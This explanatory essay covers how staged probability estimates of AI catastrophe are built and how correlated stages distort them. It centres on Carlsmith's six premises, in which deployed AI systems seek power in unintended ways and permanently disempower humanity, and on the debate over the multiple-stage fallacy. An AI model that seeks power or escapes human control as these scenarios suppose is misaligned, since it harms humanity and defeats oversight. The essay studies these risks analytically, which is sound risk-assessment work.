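# Eliciting and correcting for correlated stage probabilities in models of AI catastrophe

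## Multiplying stage probabilities to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

A staged estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) splits a path to catastrophe into events, called stages, that must all happen, gives each a probability, and multiplies these to get the probability that every stage happens. Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for accidents that need several failures in a row, but they can usually count how often a valve sticks or a pump fails. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so the probabilities have to come from people's judgment. Those people may be bad at stating probabilities, and the stages may share causes, in which case learning that one stage happened should change the probabilities one gives the others.

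Most of the probabilities that reach the public are single numbers, not broken down into stages. In September 2026 such numbers drew attention far outside the field, after Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that figure alongside others, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, for extinction caused by AI, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". These estimates are for different events, with different deadlines or none. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026). Someone who splits the path into six stages still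 has to guess the probability of each, but two people who disagree can at least find out which stage they disagree about.

### Carlsmith's six stages

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a much-discussed staged estimate of the chance that, by 2070, AI systems pursuing objectives their makers did not intend will permanently take power from humanity. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to.

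Carlsmith calls his six steps premises. The middle column of the table lists his probabilities, and the right-hand column gives their running product.

| Stage (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier stages | Probability of this stage and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
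| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

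Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization.

The first value rests on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. The 80% at stage 2 reflects his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will be necessary or very helpful for many tasks; the remaining 20% is mostly for a world in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead. He finds stage 3 the hardest to estimate. He expects full control over an AI system's objectives to be very difficult, but the stage depends only on whether a system would misbehave in the circumstances it actually meets, and whether testing would expose the dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. At stage 4 he allows for warning shots, smaller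 failures that alert people in time, and for everyone's strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He puts stage 5 at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than humanity losing control of the world. He admits that he has not thought very much about stage 6.

He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and his own checks support that caution. Using low and high values for the stages gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind.

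The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk Carlsmith is studying, because it covers only futures in which all six stages happen. A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls unprincipled. Catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm are outside the scope of the estimate.

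In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The note gives no new values for the six stages, so readers cannot tell which of them changed. No single stage had to change much, since raising each of the first five values by about 15% in relative terms, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, brings the product to 10.4%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. That figure has neither stages nor a deadline, so readers cannot treat it as an update of the 5%.

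Anyone reusing the 2021 values now would probably start with stage 1, where Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecast. Setting it to 100% and keeping the other values gives 7.9%, but keeping them is questionable. Carlsmith was hopeful at stage 3 partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended. If APS systems arrive in the first ten of those years, much of that time is lost, and the 40% should change too.

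### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The marginal probability of a stage is its probability with nothing assumed about the other stages. Its conditional probability is its probability given that stated other stages have happened; for stage B given stage A one writes P(B given A). The joint probability of several stages is the probability that they all happen. For two stages,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

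One takes the share of possible futures in which A happens, and then the share of those in which B happens as well. Adding a third stage works the same way:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of stages. Carlsmith's first three stages give 65% × 80% × 40% = 20.8%, the third entry in the right-hand column of the table. Every entry in that column is a joint probability, and the last is the overall estimate.

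The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any events, however strongly they depend on each other. An analyst who replaces a conditional probability in the rule with a marginal one must further assume that the stages are independent. Two stages are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B given A) equals P(B).

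Carlsmith makes every premise after the first conditional on all the earlier ones, so the objection that multiplying the probabilities assumes independent stages is mistaken. However, he doubts that people manage to suppose that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. This doubt is one source of the charge that long chains of this kind commit a "multiple-stage fallacy" and give estimates that are too low.

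The conditional probability of stage 5 is 40%, but its marginal probability must be far lower, since AI systems can hardly disempower humanity through misaligned power-seeking unless somebody has built them and they have begun to seek power. On Carlsmith's values, the marginal probability would be perhaps 6%, which is the 5.4% in the table plus a little for routes that skip stage 2 or stage 3. A forecaster who answers "6%" to the unconditional question may therefore agree completely with one who answers "40%" to the conditional question. If an analyst multiplies by 6% instead of 40%, the overall estimate falls to about 0.8%, because the calculation then counts the improbability of the first four stages twice.

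The probability an expert gives depends on how the question is worded, and the wording can change when someone restates an argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) shortens Carlsmith's six premises and treats them as unconditional claims, noting the change in a footnote. This doesn't affect his argument, because he disputes the arguments for the premises and doesn't multiply their probabilities. But using the same six sentences in a questionnaire whose answers will be multiplied would invite the error just described.

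Carlsmith's appendix contains a small case of dependence that one can measure. There he gives a shorter version of the argument with stage 2 left out, and puts stage 3 at 35% given stage 1 alone, against 40% given stages 1 and 2. His reason is that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a risky one is less likely to look attractive to deploy. These figures fix another that he does not state. Stage 2 has an 80% chance once stage 1 has happened, so the 35% must be an average over futures with strong incentives and futures without them:

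35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × *x*.

Solving for *x* gives 15%. By his numbers, stage 3 has a 40% chance where incentives are strong and a 15% chance where they are weak. The 15% is rough because the inputs are rounded, but the gap is much larger than the difference between 35% and 40% might suggest.

### Two stages at 40%

Suppose an expert gives only the marginal probabilities of two stages, A and B, and each is 40%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 40 and B happens in 40. The overall estimate depends on how many futures include both.

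If the stages are independent, B happens in 40% of the futures where A happens, just as it does everywhere else. That makes 16 futures, or 16%. But the 40 futures with B could all lie among the 60 without A, and then the two stages never happen together and the joint probability is 0%. Or they could be exactly the futures with A, which gives 40%. It cannot be higher, because both stages cannot happen more often than either one does. In general,

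max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The expert's two answers are consistent with any probability from 0% to 40%. The analyst gets 16% only by adding an assumption.

A common reason for the independent answer to be wrong is a shared cause, meaning a fact about the world that makes several stages more likely or less likely together. For example, companies and governments might coordinate badly in 50 of the 100 futures and well in the other 50. Each stage has a 70% chance if they coordinate badly and a 10% chance if they coordinate well, and the stages are independent within each group. Each stage still happens in 35 + 5 = 40 futures, so the expert's marginal probabilities are correct. Both stages happen in 24.5 futures of the first group (70% of 70% of 50) and 0.5 of the second, or 25 in all. The joint probability is therefore 25%, compared with the independent answer of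 16%, and learning that A has happened raises the probability of B from 40% to 62.5%.

Dependence between stages can also make the joint probability lower than 16%. For example, a frightening failure at one stage might lead to regulation that prevents a failure at the next.

All of this uncertainty comes from asking for marginal probabilities. If the expert had instead given A a 40% chance and B a 40% chance *given A*, the joint probability would be exactly 16%, without assuming independence. The figures look the same either way, so anyone judging a staged estimate has to find out whether the experts gave marginal or conditional probabilities. This matters more when there are more stages. Six stages with marginal probabilities of 40% have a joint probability of 0.4% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 40% if they are not.

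### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy wanted estimates from people other than Carlsmith. It first invited written reviews and published twelve of them. The reviewers included the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad, the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist). Most of them gave their own stage probabilities along with their objections. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

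The second group consisted of superforecasters, whom Open Philanthropy describes as people with a strong track record of accurate predictions. It recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, which recruited 21 superforecasters, ten listed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another, and took final answers in May 2023. Their survey closely followed the one given to the earlier reviewers, but also asked whether the product of their stage probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given the whole path directly.

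These exercises collected estimates for the same stages from about thirty people, which is rare for a question of this kind. The superforecasters also had track records, but on other questions, mostly with much nearer deadlines. Neither exercise scored its participants on AI questions with known answers before using their estimates. Choosing whom to ask was also difficult. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them, and that he expects this to influence his own thinking.

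### Structured expert judgment

Structured expert judgment is an established practice for obtaining numbers from experts when no other data exist. It follows a fixed, recorded procedure, with rules for questioning the experts, scoring them and combining their answers. The Classical Model, a version that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, differs from the others in its scoring. As Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it, the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The expert answers the questions of interest and also seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then calculates how surprising the true answers to the seed questions would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right. A very surprising set counts against the expert's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities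 and how often the events happen. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are, because an expert could otherwise do well by being vague.

Analysts have used the method widely. *Expert Elicitation* reports 33 separate applications between 2006 and March 2015. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists studies on ice sheets, disease spread through food and water, information security and stormwater in Chesapeake Bay, among other topics. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended the method for work on the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from each extra tonne of emissions.

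In these subjects, as with AI catastrophe, people need a probability that they can't get from the historical record. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. The permanent disempowerment of humanity has no past cases to count, and the first would come too late to help with the estimate. Smaller questions about AI are resolved, often within months, so an analyst can score experts' forecasts on them. It is less clear how well skill at such questions carries over to events decades away.

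Earlier work with the method also addressed dependence. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke names the nuclear work of the 1990s as the most influential in working out how to ask experts about dependence. That work also led to a European Union guide to the procedures in 2000.

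## Four places where correlation can distort the product

Critics of staged estimates often object that the stages are "correlated", which can refer to four different problems. An expert may take too little account of the earlier stages when judging a later one. An analyst may be unsure about several stage probabilities for the same reason. Some members of a panel may give high probabilities at every stage while others give low ones. Separate pathways to catastrophe may depend on the same facts. These problems need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make an estimate worse.

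| What moves together | How to recognise it | What ignoring it does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stages, while an expert judges each as if the earlier ones were no evidence | The expert gives the same answer with and without the earlier stages | Usually makes the product too low | Ask about each stage again, spelling out the earlier ones and what might have caused them |
| Uncertainty about several stage probabilities | A simulation draws a value for each stage separately | Makes the average too low and the spread too narrow | Draw the values together |
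| Answers across a panel | Some experts are high at every stage, others low | Makes the product of the average answers lower than the average of the experts' own products | Multiply each expert's answers before combining |
| Alternative pathways | Two pathways rely on the same fact about the world | Makes the chance of at least one pathway too high | Subtract the overlap |

### Two worlds and five stages

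Suppose a path has five stages, all affected by one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI systems. Every stage has a probability of 0.9 in the hard world and 0.3 in the easy world. The two worlds are equally likely, and the stages are independent within each. Each stage then has a marginal probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An analyst who multiplies the five marginal probabilities gets 0.6⁵ = 7.8%.

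The path is far more likely than that. All five stages happen with probability 0.9⁵ = 59.0% in the hard world and 0.3⁵ = 0.2% in the easy one, and the average of the two is 29.6%. Nearly all of that average comes from the hard world, which the analyst missed by averaging the two worlds' stage probabilities before multiplying.

The chain rule gives the same 29.6% if the expert updates after each stage. Each stage is three times as likely in the hard world as in the easy one, so every stage that happens triples the odds of the hard world.

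| Stage | Odds of hard to easy world, given all earlier stages | Probability of the hard world | Probability of the stage, given all earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.84 | 37.8% |
| 4 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 0.88 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 29.6% |

At stage 3, for example, the hard world has a probability of 0.9, so the stage's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

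By stage 5 the right answer is 89%, though the same expert would say 60% if asked about that event with no mention of the first four stages. An expert who stays at 60% throughout is ignoring four pieces of evidence. Many people would still hesitate to say 89% about something so uncertain, and a reviewer might mistake the rising numbers for overconfidence.

### Uncertainty with a common source

Some analysts give each stage a range of values. Let *x* be the probability of stage A and *y* the probability of stage B once A has happened, and suppose the analyst is unsure of both. Write E[*x*] for the average of *x* over the values the analyst thinks possible. The covariance of *x* and *y* is the average product of their distances from their own averages:

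cov(*x*, *y*) = E[(*x* − E[*x*])(*y* − E[*y*])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[*xy*] − E[*x*]E[*y*] − E[*x*]E[*y*] + E[*x*]E[*y*]. Two of these terms cancel, which leaves E[*xy*] − E[*x*]E[*y*], so

E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*).

The probability that both stages happen is E[*xy*]. Multiplying the two averages gives that answer only if the covariance is zero.

For example, suppose *x* and *y* are equally likely to be both 20% or both 60%. Each averages 40%, and the product of the averages is 16%. But the joint probability is 4% in one case and 36% in the other, which averages 20%. The 4-point difference is the covariance, since *x* and *y* are always 0.2 away from their averages in the same direction, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

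A simulation that draws *x* and *y* separately gives 16%. In half its runs it pairs a 20% with a 60%, a combination the analyst considers impossible. It also makes extreme results too rare. With six such stages, separate draws put all six at their high values in one run out of 64, while the analyst believes this has a 50% chance. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation of his own stages and acknowledged that sampling this way missed some of the correlations. The remedy is to draw the shared cause first and use it to set all the stage values for that run.

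The covariance can also be negative. If the facts that make A likely also make B unlikely, multiplying the averages gives too high an answer.

### Experts who are high or low throughout

Now suppose the 0.9s and 0.3s come from two experts. One gives 90% at each of the five stages and the other gives 30%, and both have conditioned on the earlier stages as carefully as possible. Multiplying the average answers for each stage again gives 7.8%, while averaging the experts' own products gives 29.6%.

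The arithmetic is the same as in the two-worlds example, but here the correlation describes disagreement between people. Neither expert thinks that the stages are dependent, since each gives the same figure at every stage. Carlsmith's reviewers who gave higher probabilities at one stage tended to give higher ones at the others. That pattern alone doesn't show that the stages share causes or that any reviewer conditioned badly, because differences in temperament could also produce it.

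An analyst who thinks one of the two experts is right, but has no idea which, should give 29.6%. To get this figure, the analyst multiplies each expert's conditional probabilities separately, without changing any of them, and then averages the two products.

### Pathways that share causes

A catastrophe may also come about by a path other than the one modelled. For two pathways,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

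If two paths to catastrophe each have a probability of 5% and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 5% + 5% − 0.25% = 9.75%. If each happens only when the other does, the chance is 5%. Positive dependence between paths therefore lowers the probability that at least one happens, even though positive dependence between the stages of a single path raises the probability that they all happen.

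Correlation between two unlikely pathways has a limited effect on the total probability of catastrophe. If a shared cause gives each pathway a 9% chance in one world and a 1% chance in another, equally likely world, the total is 9.59%, compared with 9.75% for two independent pathways at 5% each. Even complete overlap would only reduce it to 5%. Correlation matters more when there are many pathways. Ten independent pathways at 5% give a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe, while ten that fully coincide still give 5%. An analyst who responds to criticism about omitted pathways by listing many of them therefore has to ask how many are versions of the same scenario.

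### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known criticism of staged estimates combines under-conditioning, omitted routes and a further point about how people choose numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made it in an early 2016 Facebook post about a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2% overall. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%, roughly the result of multiplying a 90% chance at one stage by an 80% chance at the other.

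Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and finds three errors in it. First, people multiply marginal probabilities, or they try to condition on earlier stages but update too little when they only imagine that those stages happened. Second, they overlook routes that skip a stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a long enough list of stages drives any product towards zero, which tempts a motivated sceptic to add more. He advises against using the method at all.

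Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article, makes the argument more cautiously. It calls the fallacy only "purported" and allows that Silver may have been right to think in August 2015 that a Trump nomination was unlikely. His narrower mistake would be keeping the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had already passed the first four. The article adds that Trump won enough delegates at stage five to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed stage six.

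Silver's forecast shows that the error can happen. It can't show how often it happens, because Yudkowsky picked a forecast that had gone wrong.

Nate Soares, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, made the same criticism of it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six stages and 12.5% for the three-stage version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that the style of argument produced it.

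Soares also tried both versions himself. His three stages (85%, 95% and 95%) multiplied to 77%, and his six stages to about 69%. He takes the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. But the drop is small given that he doubled the number of stages and chose the numbers off the cuff. A person with firm views can evidently give high conditional probabilities, so the number of stages matters much less for them than the 1-in-2ⁿ rule suggests.

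Soares's deeper objection is that the stages may share a cause. If the first few surprising stages on a list come true, he argues, some underlying force is probably driving the whole series, so the later stages should get much higher probabilities. In replies that appear alongside the comments, Carlsmith agrees that such forces matter and says a good argument should include them as premises. In Trump's case, that means estimating the probability that he was a very effective campaigner, while allowing that he could have won without being one. But Carlsmith also thinks some arguments really do need many separate things to go one way, so the probability of, for example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, should be tiny.

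He is less sure which forces might link his own stages. To him, the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well civilisation responds. He finds it more plausible that the stages are linked through evidence about who is right, since if several of Yudkowsky's unusual predictions came true, one should trust the rest more.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how stage 4 of Carlsmith's argument, a trillion dollars of damage, affects the probability of stage 5, the disempowerment of humanity. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to cause that much damage but unable to disempower humanity. He adds that governments learned little from Covid-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot. Carlsmith had been considering a higher value for stage 5 because of Soares's first point. But he also expects that if an AI system killed 50 million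 people before anyone contained it, the backlash would be extreme, with research bans and threats of force between states. Such a backlash would make stage 5 less likely after stage 4, while Soares's points make it more likely, so an analyst can't assume that every correction for dependence will raise the overall probability.

### Do people condition too little?

The chain rule is exact, so a claim of systematic bias needs evidence that people misjudge the conditional probabilities in a consistent direction. People accused of this bias usually deny it. Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional, that he had looked for alternative routes and found none comparably likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before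 anyone called the method a fallacy. His post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) treats Yudkowsky's list as describing one way to get predictive modelling wrong.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why intending to account for correlation might not be enough. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, that would perhaps mean cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the obstacles to reviving people would be smaller too. Kaufman had some 30 probabilities, and would have had to adjust all the later ones to reflect this.

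The same dispute recurred over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, the product of five stages:

- somebody builds superintelligent agents (90%);
- ordinary training fails to align them (30%);
- better methods fail as well (30%);
- nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%);
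- the systems are able to defeat humanity (80%).

He said he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling yourself you are doing this is no protection.

We can't tell from the numbers alone who is right. If the failure of ordinary training is evidence that alignment is hard, better methods should be more likely to fail too, so using 30% for both might look suspicious. Raising the second 30% to 50% would bring the total to 4.3%. But Bentham's Bulldog may already have raised that figure to 30% from, say, 15%. To check, a reader would need to know what probability he would have given without assuming that ordinary training had failed.

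Experiments offer some independent evidence. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told 450 people how many blue and orange balls each of two bags contained. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants gave the probability that it had chosen each bag. One group saw the ball's colour before answering. A second group answered before seeing it, supposing it was, for example, blue. A third group answered in advance for both colours. Experts who suppose that four stages have happened and then judge a fifth face a task similar to the second group's.

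People who saw the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who only imagined one colour missed it by about 4 points more, and they also updated too little on the evidence. When a colour is three times as likely to come from one bag as from the other, seeing it should triple the odds. Aina and colleagues estimate that participants who saw the ball behaved as if it multiplied the odds by about 2.3, and those who imagined it as if by about 2.

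An expert who doubled the odds in the two-worlds example, instead of tripling them, would give 0.60, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.86, for a product of 23.6% when the correct figure is 29.6%. The claim that people under-condition therefore has some support, but an error of this size explains only a small part of the gap between 29.6% and 7.8%. The error could well be larger for AI, because the participants knew exactly what was in each bag, while an expert has to think of the shared cause before updating on it. Imagining the ball also reduced accuracy more when the evidence was stronger, and the early stages of a path to catastrophe would be strong evidence to someone who had thought them unlikely.

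Answering for both colours removed most of the extra error when one bag's share of blue equalled the other's share of orange, but it did not help otherwise. The hard and easy worlds lack this symmetry, since a stage happens 90% of the time in one and fails 70% of the time in the other. Asking experts to consider both outcomes of a stage may therefore be less useful than it sounds. More generally, *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) refers to a recent empirical consensus that reducing uncertainty improves this kind of reasoning.

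There is little direct evidence that staged forecasts of real events come out too low. A commenter on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, who had made predictions for a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time, and did not recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is only one person's recollection, and the questions mostly had near deadlines, but Yudkowsky's side has also offered mainly single cases.

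### How much omitted routes matter

One argument on the forum LessWrong is that under-conditioning does more damage than omitting routes. Five stages that can each happen or fail give 32 combinations, but most stories that end in an AI takeover go through nearly all of the stages, which leaves little probability for other routes. Under-conditioning can affect every stage after the first, even when an expert tries hard to avoid it. Someone who supposes that another person's first three predictions came true should start trusting that person's fourth, but this is hard to do without understanding the worldview behind the predictions.

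Carlsmith's judgments support the part of the LessWrong argument about omitted routes. He would add a percentage point or two for them, which multiplies his 5% by only 1.2 to 1.4, and he told Soares that he did not think they came close to half of the total risk. However, correcting the under-conditioning that Aina and colleagues measured would multiply the total in the two-worlds example by only about 1.25. The LessWrong argument therefore holds only if AI experts condition a good deal worse than the members of the public who judged coloured balls in that experiment. That is plausible, for the reasons above, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

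Omitted routes matter more when the modelled outcome is narrow. Harms lists several that the 2.6% estimate leaves out, including people using AI to do terrible harm, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual loss of human influence through competition. Bentham's Bulldog estimated misuse separately at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. The chance of at least one of the two is 10.4% if they are independent and 8% if they overlap as much as possible. Including misuse therefore changes the total far more than the degree of overlap does.

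### Middling answers and overrated conjunctions

Yudkowsky's claim about middling probabilities fits the results of an experiment run for another purpose. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students learn the proportions of solid and striped marbles in each of five boxes by repeated sampling. For the two boxes with 95% solid marbles, the students put the chance of drawing a solid one at 82% or 83% on average. If six stages should each be assigned 95%, their product is 74%, but assigning each 83% gives a product of 33%.

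The same students overrated unlikely draws. They put the chance of drawing a striped marble at about 25% when 5% of the marbles in the box were striped, and at 33% when 20% were. If two independent stages each deserve 20%, their product is 4%, but rating each at 33% raises it to 11%. A preference for middling answers therefore lowers the product when stages are near-certain and raises it when they are unlikely. Yudkowsky's point holds against a sceptic who pads a list with things that would almost certainly happen anyway, but it has less force against a chain like Carlsmith's, in which two of the six stages are at 40%.

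Nilsson and colleagues were mainly interested in conjunctions, events in which several things all happen. They asked the students to estimate the chance of drawing, say, a solid marble from one box and a striped one from another. The students overestimated these joint probabilities by 17 to 18 points on average, compared with 3 to 4 points for single draws. In about half the cases, they rated the pair as more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be. More practice with the boxes did not reduce the overestimation, but memory aids showing the single probabilities did.

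A weighted average describes most of the students' answers better than multiplication does. With a weight of 0.8 on the less likely event, probabilities of 50% and 80% combine to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. Multiplying them, which is correct for independent draws, gives 40%.

People make similar mistakes about real events. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about pairs of possible events, such as a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon within ten years and a substantial fall in terrorism over the same period. The average answers were 39% for the attack, 27% for the fall and 26% for both. Across all the problems, 56% of the sets of answers broke the rules of probability, often because participants gave the conjunction a probability between those of its parts. On another 28% of trials, participants came close to multiplying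 their two answers, as if the events were independent, although the researchers had chosen events that were not.

The participants also seem to have paid little attention to the direction of the dependence. The first event made the second less likely in eight of the 16 problems and more likely in the other eight. Multiplying the average answers for the single events gives about 13% for the "less likely" problems and 17% for the "more likely" ones. The average answers for the conjunctions were 29% and 36%, roughly double in both cases.

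The participants were students and online volunteers judging two events at a time, and experts judging six stages may behave differently. Still, the results matter to anyone who checks a product of stages against a direct estimate of the whole path, as the survey invited the superforecasters to do. If the direct estimate is higher, the stage probabilities may be too low, as Yudkowsky would expect, or the direct estimate may be too high because people overrate conjunctions. The difference alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong.

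A forecast can also be decomposed without multiplying stages. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) deals with a method in which the forecaster estimates a quantity separately under each of several conditions, then averages the estimates, weighting each by the probability of its condition. In the two-worlds example, the forecaster would average estimates for the whole path of 59.0% in the hard world and 0.2% in the easy one. Averaging doesn't compound errors the way multiplying does. If five stage probabilities are each 10% too low in relative terms, their product is 41% too low, but if the estimates for the two worlds are each 10% too low, their average is also 10% too low. The forecaster still has to estimate the path within each world, which may require multiplying stages.

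### Correcting twice

Analysts who have read about the multiple-stage fallacy may be tempted to raise any product of stages, on the grounds that the stages are surely correlated. If the experts conditioned properly, the correlation is already in their answers. Dividing the covariance identity by E[*x*] shows where it went:

P(B given A) = E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*) / E[*x*].

If *x* and *y* are either both 20% or both 60%, this gives 40% + 4%/40% = 50%. A careful expert who hears that A has happened will say 50%, and multiplying 40% by 50% gives the correct 20%. An analyst who then adds the 4 points of covariance gets 24%.

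The mistake can be much larger with more stages. In the two-worlds example, the correct total is 3.8 times the product of the marginal probabilities. If an analyst applies that factor to the 23.6% estimate of an expert who conditioned incompletely, in the way Aina and colleagues' participants did, the result is 90%, which is impossible because the first stage has a probability of only 60%. The correct factor is 1.25 for this expert and 1 for an expert who conditioned fully.

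Before adjusting anything, the analyst therefore has to find out what each number already includes. Probabilities can rise along the chain even if an expert has conditioned too little, and they can stay flat despite adequate conditioning because later stages may be harder to reach. A better check is to compare the expert's probability for a stage, given that the earlier stages have occurred, with their probability when the earlier stages are left open, and to ask them to explain any difference.

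## Setting up the study: stages, shared causes and the panel

Before asking anyone for a probability, an analyst has to decide how finely to divide the path to catastrophe into stages, whether to list the steps towards catastrophe or the ways of avoiding it, which shared causes to model, and whom to ask. These decisions determine which conditional probabilities the experts must judge. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, made most of these decisions for a method it published in December 2025, together with an application to cyberattacks.

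### How finely to split the path

An expert asked about a whole catastrophe has to keep many things in mind at once. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this reduces accuracy and that people find smaller stages easier to estimate. Smaller stages also reveal bottlenecks, the unlikely stages that keep the overall probability low, where a safety measure or further research may do the most good. An analyst can also match a narrow stage to narrow evidence, such as an AI system's score on a test of one skill.

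But splitting can also make an estimate less accurate. Someone asked whether a government's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed, by whatever means. If the analyst lists particular means instead, the list will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms at different stages. One might judge Carlsmith's stage 4, a trillion dollars of damage, while picturing a market crash caused by automated trading, and another might judge stage 5, the disempowerment of humanity, while picturing a covert takeover. Both answers could be reasonable, but the crash would rarely lead to disempowerment and the takeover might do little visible damage beforehand, so multiplying the two answers doesn't give the probability of either scenario.

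Murray and colleagues keep splitting stages, within some limits, until an expert could estimate the probability of each one. They leave out steps that help but aren't necessary, steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, and steps whose outcome would lead to a different scenario. They also don't split a step when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

Carlsmith's stage 2 (strong incentives to build APS systems) breaks the rule against unnecessary steps, as the shorter version in his appendix shows. A separate stage for a warning shot would break the rule about diverging paths, because a world that has just had a frightening accident and regulated AI is on a different path from one that hasn't.

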